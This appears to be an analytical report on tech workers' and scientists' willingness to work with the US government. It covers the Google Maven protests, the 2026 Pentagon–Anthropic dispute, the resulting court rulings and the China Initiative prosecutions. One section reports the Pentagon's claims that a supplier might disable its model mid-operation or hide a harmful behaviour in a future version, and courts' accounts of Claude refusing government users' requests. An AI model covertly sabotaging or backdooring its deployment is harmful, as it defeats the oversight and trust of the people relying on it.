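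These surveys all predate the war in Ukraine and the arrival of chatbots. More recent surveys have mostly covered other groups. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer-science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Among the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 48% had no concern about military use of their work and 30% were concerned. When respondents ranked what mattered in a job, they put pay first and ethical concerns last.

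In a February 2026 poll, 53% of Americans said AI companies should be allowed to restrict military uses, and 29% said the companies must give the military full access (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026). The respondents were members of the general public, polled during the Anthropic dispute, so the results are weak evidence about engineers' views.

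### How one employee in 20 changed the policy

Google gave in to the Maven protest even though only about a quarter of AI specialists disliked Pentagon work and only one in 20 Google employees signed the letter. A firm has to weigh what a contract earns against what its angriest employees could cost it, and it doesn't have to follow the average opinion of its staff. The neutral majority hardly affects that decision, because someone who doesn't mind Maven is unlikely to resign over Google dropping it.

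Maven was worth a few million dollars, and in 2018 companies were competing fiercely for AI engineers. If a contract makes $2 million a year in profit and replacing a specialist costs $500,000, losing four specialists in a year would eliminate the profit. If the contract made $200 million, it would take 400. Google's real figures are not public, but the threat of resignations mattered far more when the contract was small. Google also had to protect its reputation among potential hires.

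The letter may also have worked by showing people that they were not alone. In Abdalla and colleagues' survey, 30% of students were concerned about military use, but they guessed that only 17% of their field would be. People who think they are in a tiny minority usually keep quiet, and a visible, growing list of names quickly corrects that impression.

### Why 2026 was different

Military AI spending had grown. The Pentagon's budget for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, and companies were spending to win a share. Between 2022 and 2024, nine AI firms with defence business, together with their employees, raised their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon by about 60%, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted terms similar to Google's. In 2018 Google could drop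 out of a pilot project with little to lose. By 2026 its managers could say that refusing would give the business to competitors, and they had seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic for holding out.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave defence work a cause that many engineers could support, and showed how much a modern army depends on software. It is hard to say how many minds the war changed, because nobody seems to have surveyed the same engineers before and after. Most of RAND's respondents already considered Russia a serious threat, and accepted force in defence of allies, a year before the invasion. When CSET asked, before the war, what would make people more willing to take Pentagon work, 40% of those who already felt positive said a greater foreign threat would, but only 9% of those who felt negative did. So the war probably made supporters keener and gave executives a better argument,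 without winning over many objectors.

Staff had also lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that made organising easy in 2018. A DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues hadn't heard of the contract. A third of those who signed the April letter asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation.

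Employees could still organise, though. In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google employees signed a petition for job protection, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). That is more than four times the known number who signed the letter on classified work, and slightly more than signed against Maven. Some employees may have thought it safer to ask about severance pay than to criticise a Pentagon contract. But the simplest explanation is that more of them were worried about their jobs, and people who fear for their jobs are less able to threaten to leave.

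### Would a less careful supplier take the work?

The most common argument against refusing is that somebody else will do the job with fewer scruples. In April 2026 the pollster YouGov, in *Technology and Society* (2026), put one version to Americans: AI weapons will be built anyway, so the question is "who will build them and for what purpose". Maven seems to support this argument. The protest led Google to leave, but Palantir took over, and the Pentagon has since made the system a core part of its operations. Defenders of military work add that an elected government should decide how to fight, and that soldiers are safer with good tools. Students in the 2026 survey often reasoned that if they turned a job down, the company would hire someone else.

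The argument for careful suppliers taking military work depends on whether they can influence how the military uses their technology. Brad Smith defended Microsoft's pursuit of JEDI on those grounds, and just under half of CSET's respondents named influence over the Pentagon as a good reason to work with it. To have that influence, a supplier needs to know how its technology is used and have some power to object. Google has no veto under its 2026 contract, has agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, and cannot monitor what happens on classified networks. A careful supplier on those terms may still build a more reliable model than a rival would, which matters if the rival's model would misidentify targets, but it can't prevent a use that it considers wrong.

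Refusal can also have more effect when few companies can supply the product. Plenty of firms could have sorted drone video in 2018, but only a handful make the most capable AI models. If they all declined certain uses, the Pentagon would have to wait, accept weaker models or negotiate. The signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" asked Google and OpenAI for something like this. OpenAI signed its own agreement, with some stated limits, within hours of the Pentagon's move to blacklist Anthropic.

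## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic do to cooperation?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its ban on two military uses of its Claude models, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Within two months the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model. The Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with the company by then, but Anthropic kept helping the government with cyber defence and testing.

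### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. The court ruled largely for Anthropic, but its chronology rests mostly on undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and fires, all without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means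 of enforcing either ban and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on killing without human supervision and on surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill unsupervised, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Claude might, for instance, collect more about Americans than its user intended.

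In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule. By then both sides were arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave The New York Times an interview on the subject.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk (a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems) or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

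Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

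### Why the Pentagon saw a security risk

Michael also wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought somebody had crossed its red lines. He later told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation in a conversation with a military software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

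This worry doesn't depend on Anthropic being malicious, because a commander who has built a model into a plan cannot stop to negotiate by telephone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

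The memorandum's technical claim was much weaker. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Once installed, the model does not change, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. Each new version is a newly trained model that goes through the same tests. The government offered no evidence against this description. By the summer it had stopped relying on the fear that Anthropic might shut the model down mid-operation, and argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version.

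That fear has a basis, because testers could miss a hidden behaviour in a system that nobody fully understands. The Pentagon was in roughly the same position as the cryptographers who could not rule out a backdoor in the NSA's random-number generator. But the cryptographers eventually had emails and leaked memos to support their suspicion, while the Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with anything or planned to. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other companies' opaque models. By the government's own account, the difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic.

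The government said it had lost trust in Anthropic and used that as a legal ground for excluding the company as a supplier, whereas in the earlier disputes it was mostly researchers who said they had lost trust. During the negotiations, Michael had asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Challenges under the newer law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

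| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the harm is | Sabotage or subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, theft of data or other manipulation of information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First decision | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Refused to pause the exclusion, 8 April |
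| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |

The courts split partly because the laws they applied are worded differently. The California court had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary," a word the Pentagon's instructions had linked to foreign intelligence services and terrorists, and found that the company did not fit the definition. The appeals judges applied a law that covers anyone. Even so, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that they relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

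The courts also interpreted the same events differently. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the argument over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

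The two courts' disagreement about free speech is harder to attribute to wording. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, which any customer may insist on, while the California court held that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

The timing of the ultimatum supports the appeals court's position. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused, and tied it to the contract term. The California court could point out that the dispute was already in the newspapers, and that the Pentagon had worked under the same two bans for two years without calling them a security risk. Michael's memorandum also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result, although the Pentagon's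 rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but not why Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including non-military business. The California court saw the order as making an example of the company, and its account fits the evidence better on that point.

The appeals judges had signalled their views early. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who would dissent in September, called Hegseth's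 decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, and its contractors may not use Claude in their work for it. The California ruling went against the much wider ban that Trump and Hegseth had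 announced.

### How staff and rival companies reacted

Employees of Google and OpenAI signed open letters, and some also filed a brief for Anthropic in the appeals case, in their personal capacities, within days of the lawsuit. In California, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understood how the technology could go wrong. They supported Anthropic even though their employers competed with it and wanted the government as a customer.

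The evidence on whether their warning came true is mixed. Protest continued, including an April letter by Google employees against classified work. Many signatories stayed anonymous, but they could as easily have feared retaliation from Google as from the government. The government argued that Anthropic "continues to speak freely". Counting protesters cannot settle the question, because it does not show how many people decided to keep quiet.

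The few people known to have resigned from OpenAI and Google were objecting to their own employers' military contracts, so their departures are only indirect evidence of how they viewed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google later signed one too. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Google cannot monitor what the military does with its models on classified networks, and Anthropic couldn't have detected violations of its terms either. But Anthropic's two bans were binding, while Google's limits apparently are not, so any violation of the bans that came to light would have been a breach of contract.

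What happened to Anthropic can't be the only reason OpenAI gave in, since OpenAI had presumably been negotiating before the designation. Hegseth had also said on 24 February, before any company had been punished, that other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. The example may have influenced Google more, since its contract came two months later.

The dispute showed that a refusal could be expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the full ban would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. These figures come from Anthropic, which had good reason to stress the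 damage, and the court's injunction prevented much of the loss.

Some of the alarm came from customers reacting to the breadth of the announcement Hegseth posted. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. After the September ruling, the trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now faced more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA's members sell to the government, and it had backed Anthropic in court.

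### Why the NSA kept using Anthropic's model

On 7 April, less than a month after suing the government, Anthropic announced that it would use a new model called Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The company did not release Mythos publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, then gave access to government partners and offered national security customers free help securing critical software. On 17 April Amodei discussed further collaboration with senior White House officials.

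Agencies that cut off Claude within days of Trump's order were soon interested in Mythos, as the California court's record and Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* show.

| Part of the government | After the order of 27 February | From April |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Cancelled its contracts and ordered Claude's removal within 180 days | Kept the exclusion, which the appeals court upheld |
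| NSA, inside the Pentagon | Covered by the Pentagon's exclusion | Had access to Mythos |
| Commerce Department | Several offices removed Anthropic's products | Its AI testing body, CAISI, had access to Mythos |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | Reportedly began deploying Mythos |

The NSA's access depended on an exception to the Pentagon's policy. By August, according to New York Times reporting cited by DiMolfetta, the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to judge how well the model could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Anthropic's terms for military users had always allowed offensive cyber operations. The exception therefore covered work the two sides had never disputed, and neither had to give way on the two bans to allow it.

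Anthropic still had to trust the NSA to some extent. The agency's work is intercepting communications, and mass surveillance of Americans was one of the two uses Anthropic had gone to court over. The company cannot see what users ask of a model installed on Pentagon systems. If the NSA's copy runs on such a system, Anthropic has only the agency's word that it isn't sifting through Americans' messages. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, has said that people will always check that its use of AI complies with the law. But Anthropic had complained in the negotiations that the law had not caught up with what AI can do.

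The California court took the government's eagerness for Mythos as a sign that it had never really feared sabotage. A more charitable reading is that the Pentagon could consider a supplier too unpredictable for weapons but still useful in supervised experiments, though the government submitted no evidence to explain the difference. Both laws also require the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available before it excludes a supplier, and a supervised exception looks very much like such a measure.

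Access to Mythos did not depend only on trust in Anthropic. In April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, had no access, although its work was closer to the model's advertised purpose than much of the NSA's. The NSA had a strong practical reason to want the most capable hacking model it could find, whatever it thought of the company. Anthropic wanted software flaws fixed before attackers found them, and wanted to repair its standing in Washington. Either motive could have kept it cooperating without much goodwill towards Hegseth.

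Cooperation on defence and testing could therefore continue while the two sides fought over weapons and surveillance. The court helped by blocking the government-wide ban on 26 March, before most of the work on Mythos began, so it is unclear whether civilian agencies would have come back without a judge's order. The case also involves one company with a model that few others could match, so a supplier with an ordinary product might not have got an exception.

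The military has since tried to depend less on any one supplier. Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, is building systems that can switch between models from different makers. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Axios that he wanted "no politics" in the choice and would even include a Chinese model if operators needed one. A June directive required defence and intelligence agencies to buy from a range of suppliers while forming close partnerships with industry.

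The NSA's own arrangement proved easy to interrupt. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, in the summer because of a separate dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls.

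## What did the China Initiative and visa cases do to scientists' willingness to work with the government?

Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, and several of the best-known cases collapsed. A scientist accused of hiding ties to China could lose a laboratory and a salary long before a judge weighed the evidence. Many scientists of Chinese descent said they were afraid to apply for federal grants, and scientists who had worked with colleagues in China won less federal money than similar scientists who hadn't. But part of the chill seems to have set in before the programme began, and most of the people affected stayed in the United States.

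### Spying, and filling in forms

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 under its National Security Division, according to the law firm Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022). The initiative's stated aim was to stop Chinese economic espionage, but most of the academics charged were accused of leaving information off forms. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) write in *Caught in the Crossfire* that the most prominent accusation was failing to disclose relationships with Chinese institutions on federal grant applications.

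The charges differ a good deal in what prosecutors have to prove.

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | One case and its end |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | Theft of a trade secret to benefit a foreign government | Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for drinks-can coatings: 14 years in prison |
| Grant fraud | A scheme to get a funder's money by deceiving it | Anming Hu, an engineer: acquitted |
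| False statements about foreign ties | A knowing lie that could influence a federal decision | Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist: convicted, two days in jail and six months of home confinement |
| Visa fraud | A knowing lie on a visa application | Tang Juan, a cancer researcher: charges dropped |

Agencies have good reasons to ask about foreign posts. Someone with a full-time job in Fuzhou can't also work full time in Kansas, and a funder may not want to pay for work that China is already paying for. But a researcher may leave a post off the form to deceive the agency or because they misread the question, and the omission looks the same either way.

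The rules also tightened around activity that universities had recently promoted. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 80% of those who answered the question said their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, and only 3.4% said it still did. China was the most common foreign partner on papers supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, with nearly 7,000 joint papers in 2017, according to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*.

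### The government's case

Some of the alleged theft was real, and researchers committed some of it. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple, worked for ten years in laboratories at a children's hospital in Ohio. They set up a company in China to sell a technique they had taken from the hospital, pleaded guilty, and went to prison for about two and a half years each. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Song Guo Zheng, a medical professor at Ohio State University, hid his Chinese funding while using about $4 million in NIH grants. He admitted lying to investigators and received a 37-month prison sentence.

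Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division from late 2021, described the wider threat in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He cited four recent prosecutions for espionage involving China, stolen semiconductor technology, and a hacking campaign against Microsoft's email servers with thousands of victims. Chinese agents had also threatened people living in the United States to make them return to China. Many of those targets were Chinese immigrants, so the department had some claim to be protecting the people who came to fear it.

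Chinese state recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program also paid scientists abroad to bring their expertise to China, and some recruits did not disclose it. University research is usually published, so there is often no trade secret to steal. An investigator who suspected a professor of working for another government might therefore have only the disclosure form to take to court, which helps explain why a programme against espionage brought so many cases about disclosure.

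### Three professors

Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, taught nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee. The FBI watched him for nearly two years without finding evidence of spying. In February 2020 prosecutors charged him with defrauding NASA by hiding a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. NASA is barred from funding joint work with Chinese institutions. At the trial in June 2021 the lead agent admitted that he had wrongly told the university that Hu was linked to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict. In September the judge acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he had meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university had already fired him, but later gave him his job back.

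Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was the first professor arrested under the programme, in August 2019, over an undisclosed post at Fuzhou University. A jury convicted him in April 2022 of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud verdicts that September because Tao had done the work the government paid for, and later sentenced him to time already served on the remaining count. In July 2024, almost five years after his arrest, an appeals court overturned that conviction too, ruling by two votes to one that his answer on a university form could not have affected any federal funding decision. In 2025 Tao sued the university, which had dismissed him.

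The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT and a US citizen. After agents arrested him on 14 January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese appointments from the Department of Energy, and MIT paid for his defence. A year later, prosecutors dropped the case after energy officials said the department had not required him to disclose the appointments. Chen told The New York Times that he wasn't sure he would ever feel safe applying for government money again.

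Chen is one of the few people whose later behaviour is on record. He moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) mention his move in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* as an example of scientists steering away from sensitive subjects.

Hu and Chen were cleared and Tao's convictions were overturned, but only after each had spent at least a year as a defendant. Other academics were justly convicted. Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, had lied to investigators about his part in the Thousand Talents Program and hidden the income from the tax authorities. His case shows that disclosure charges could lead to a conviction when the defendant had clearly lied.

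### The question about military service

In the summer of 2020 the Justice Department charged several Chinese researchers with visa fraud. They had answered no when the visa form asked whether they had ever served in the military, but prosecutors said they belonged to the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Several had worked at the army's medical universities, and their lawyers argued that an honest person might well answer no because these universities employ civilians as well as soldiers.

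Tang Juan, a visiting researcher at the University of California, Davis, took refuge in the Chinese consulate in San Francisco before agents arrested her. In July 2021, days before her trial, the Justice Department dropped its cases against her and four other researchers, who had worked at Stanford, Indiana University and two other University of California campuses. It said recent developments had led it to reassess the prosecutions. Defence lawyers had obtained a draft FBI report in which the bureau's analysts doubted that the visa question helped much in finding people who stole technology. Some of the defendants had also already been in custody or under restrictions for about as long as any sentence they were likely to get.

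Officials had nonetheless considered the arrests a success. In December 2020 John Demers, Olsen's predecessor, said that more than 1,000 researchers with hidden links to the Chinese military had left the country since the summer. Nobody outside the government can check that figure or tell how many of those who left had hidden such links. Researchers with nothing to hide also had a reason to leave once a wrong answer on a visa form could mean months in jail.

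### Counting the outcomes

The Justice Department never defined what made a case part of the China Initiative, so the most complete count comes from journalists at MIT Technology Review. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 were about research integrity, mostly undisclosed ties.

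About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. That share is low for federal prosecutors, who win nearly all the cases they bring, partly because many of the defendants were in China, where American courts could not try them, and other cases were still open. The research cases are a better guide to what a professor might fear, because nearly all of those defendants could be tried in the United States, and a striking number of their cases failed.

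The 90% figure explains why scientists of Chinese descent felt that the programme was aimed at them, but it doesn't establish whether investigators were biased. A programme aimed at the Chinese government will find the people that government recruits, and it recruits heavily among scientists born in China. Testing for bias would require a comparison with scientists of other origins who left similar positions off their forms, and there is no public count of them.

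Olsen ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. He said he believed genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had fed a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also spoke of an "erosion of trust" that could harm national security. His division would from then on supervise research cases itself and consider whether the person had meant to deceive and whether the lie mattered. Correcting an earlier omission would count in a scientist's favour.

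The cases already in court went ahead. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the department continued to "stand behind them", and Tao's trial began the next month. David Laufman, a former head of the department's counterintelligence section, welcomed the name change and said China would remain a relentless threat.

### What scientists told the surveys

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-American academics between December 2021 and March 2022. Chen was exonerated and the programme ended during those months, so some people answered before the news and some after. In the survey, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wished to avoid applying for more.

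The 72% consists of 51% who felt unsafe and 21% who were unsure. The 45% said they had considered avoiding federal grants because of the political climate, which doesn't mean they stopped applying. Among all respondents, that share was 34%. Similarly, those who had thought about leaving had not necessarily made plans to go.

The sample is the bigger problem. The survey was run for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Chen's arrest, and invitations went out through its members and 11 Chinese-American professional associations. The response rate is unknown. Xie and colleagues say that people who felt harmed were more likely to take part, and that respondents knew the survey's purpose. Both effects would exaggerate the fear in the results.

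Two earlier surveys, by teams at the University of Michigan and the University of Arizona, reached people in different ways.

| | Xie and colleagues | Michigan | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2021 to March 2022 | July to August 2021 | May to July 2021 |
| Who answered | 1,304 Chinese-American academics | 295 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities | 1,060 scientists with Chinese surnames, including students |
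| Response rate | Unknown | 32% | 6.8% |
| Fear | 51% felt unsafe | 59% felt unsafe | 51% felt fear or anxiety about US government surveillance |
| Federal money | 34% had considered avoiding grants | 28% had considered avoiding grants | 38% had found funding harder to get because of their race or origin |
| Leaving | 61% had thought about it | 32% had thought about moving to Asia | 42% said investigations had affected their plans to stay |

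The results are similar, but they would also agree if all three samples attracted worried people. The Michigan survey allows a rough test, because its team knew how many people it had invited. Of those 927 people, about 174 said they felt unsafe, so at least 19% did, even if everyone who didn't reply felt safe. The same calculation gives at least 9% for avoiding grants. The true figures are probably a good deal higher. So the fear can't be an artefact of who chose to answer, although its extent is uncertain.

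The Arizona team also surveyed 889 scientists without Chinese surnames. About 12% of them reported fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 51% of the Chinese group. General unease about the government in 2021 can't explain a gap that large.

Respondents to Xie and colleagues' survey had lost confidence that working with the government was safe, more than they had lost the wish to do it. Of the 445 who had thought of avoiding federal grants, 84% said they were afraid of legal liability if they made a mistake on a form. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

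### Who left

Xie and colleagues also used a large database of scientific papers to estimate how many scientists had moved from the United States to China. They counted authors with Chinese surnames whose first paper listed a US address and who later published from China and no longer from the United States. By this measure, 1,062 scientists moved in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, a rise of 40% in three years.

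But the number had also risen by 49% in the three years before, from 715 in 2015. The later increase was larger in absolute terms, at 428 people against 347, but slightly smaller in percentage terms. Whether the trend "picked up speed" after 2018, as Xie and colleagues write, therefore depends on the measure. The dates are also imprecise, since a scientist who moves in 2018 may not publish from the new address until 2019 or 2020.

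Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain*, a summary of the published version of the paper, reports a more dramatic 75% increase in departures after the initiative began. It counts departures to all countries, which rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, but doesn't explain which years the 75% compares. If it compares the yearly average for 2019 to 2021 with the average for 2010 to 2018, steady growth of about 10% a year would by itself produce a 74% rise. The 75% figure is therefore poor evidence that the initiative drove people out.

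Xie and colleagues list fast-growing research budgets, generous pay, high prestige and capable colleagues as attractions of working in China in these years. The share of leavers who went to China (including Hong Kong) grew from 48% to 67%, and the number going there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760. The number going anywhere else also rose, from about 470 to about 865, which Chinese money can't explain. These are counts, not rates, so that rise may simply reflect growth in the number of Chinese-born scientists working in the United States, which had probably been increasing too.

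Xie and colleagues stress that the scientists who returned to China were a very small part of the Chinese-American scientific workforce. About 87% of Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2005 and 2015 intended to stay in the United States.

### Scientists with Chinese co-authors, compared with others

Three research teams compared the scientists most exposed to suspicion with similar people who were less exposed, which the surveys and migration counts could not do. They used difference-in-differences, which means measuring how much each group changed after a certain date and subtracting one change from the other. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

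In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied an NIH campaign that ran alongside the prosecutions. In August 2018 the NIH director wrote to American universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the resulting investigations had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the known cases involved China. Some of those scientists lost their grants or jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation. Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries.

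After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer papers than expected from the comparison group, and their papers drew about 10% fewer citations. The two groups had followed similar trends before then. Jia and colleagues can't tell whether citations fell because the work was weaker or because other scientists had become less inclined to cite it.

The effect was no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than elsewhere. Lost grants and dismissals were therefore probably not the main cause, since they would have done the most damage where they happened. Scientists everywhere seem to have read the same news and become careful. Of 12 scientists interviewed, two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and others described having to choose between federal money and their Chinese partners, because any mistake in reporting a joint project could get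 them into trouble.

That choice affects what "willingness to cooperate" means here. A scientist who drops a Chinese partner to stay eligible for NIH grants is still working with the American government, perhaps more obediently than before. Several interviewees had done something like this and had moved to new topics as a result. Their work may have suffered, but they hadn't stopped working with the government.

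Li and colleagues matched 6,926 American scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than expected from the second group's funding. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second. Scientists in the first group who changed topic lost less money, except in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, where changing topic was associated with even larger losses. Changing topic didn't protect scientists of Asian descent either.

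Li and colleagues counted awards, not applications, so the 17.5% drop in grants won could mean that scientists applied less often or that reviewers and officials turned down more applications. Only the first would be a loss of willingness. The closest substitute for a count of applications comes from the journal Science, cited by Xie and colleagues. Applications to the National Science Foundation, the main funder of basic research outside medicine, fell by 17% between 2011 and 2020, and by 28% among Asian American scientists. The larger fall among Asian American scientists would fit with their having become warier of federal money. But most of that period came before the China Initiative, and the two figures don't show when the gap opened.

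### Did the programme cause it?

The pandemic could explain some of these changes, because China closed its borders, travel stopped, and anti-Asian hostility grew in the United States, but it can't explain all of them. In Jia and colleagues' data, the decline begins in 2019 and remains when they leave out papers about Covid. It is also larger in fields that depend more on NIH money, a pattern the pandemic wouldn't be expected to produce. Li and colleagues found that scientists' topics also began to shift in 2019. The pandemic is harder to rule out as an explanation for the survey answers, since all three surveys took place during it. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents had been insulted outside work in the previous year. Among those who felt unsafe, 65% blamed anti-Asian violence and 67% blamed government investigations.

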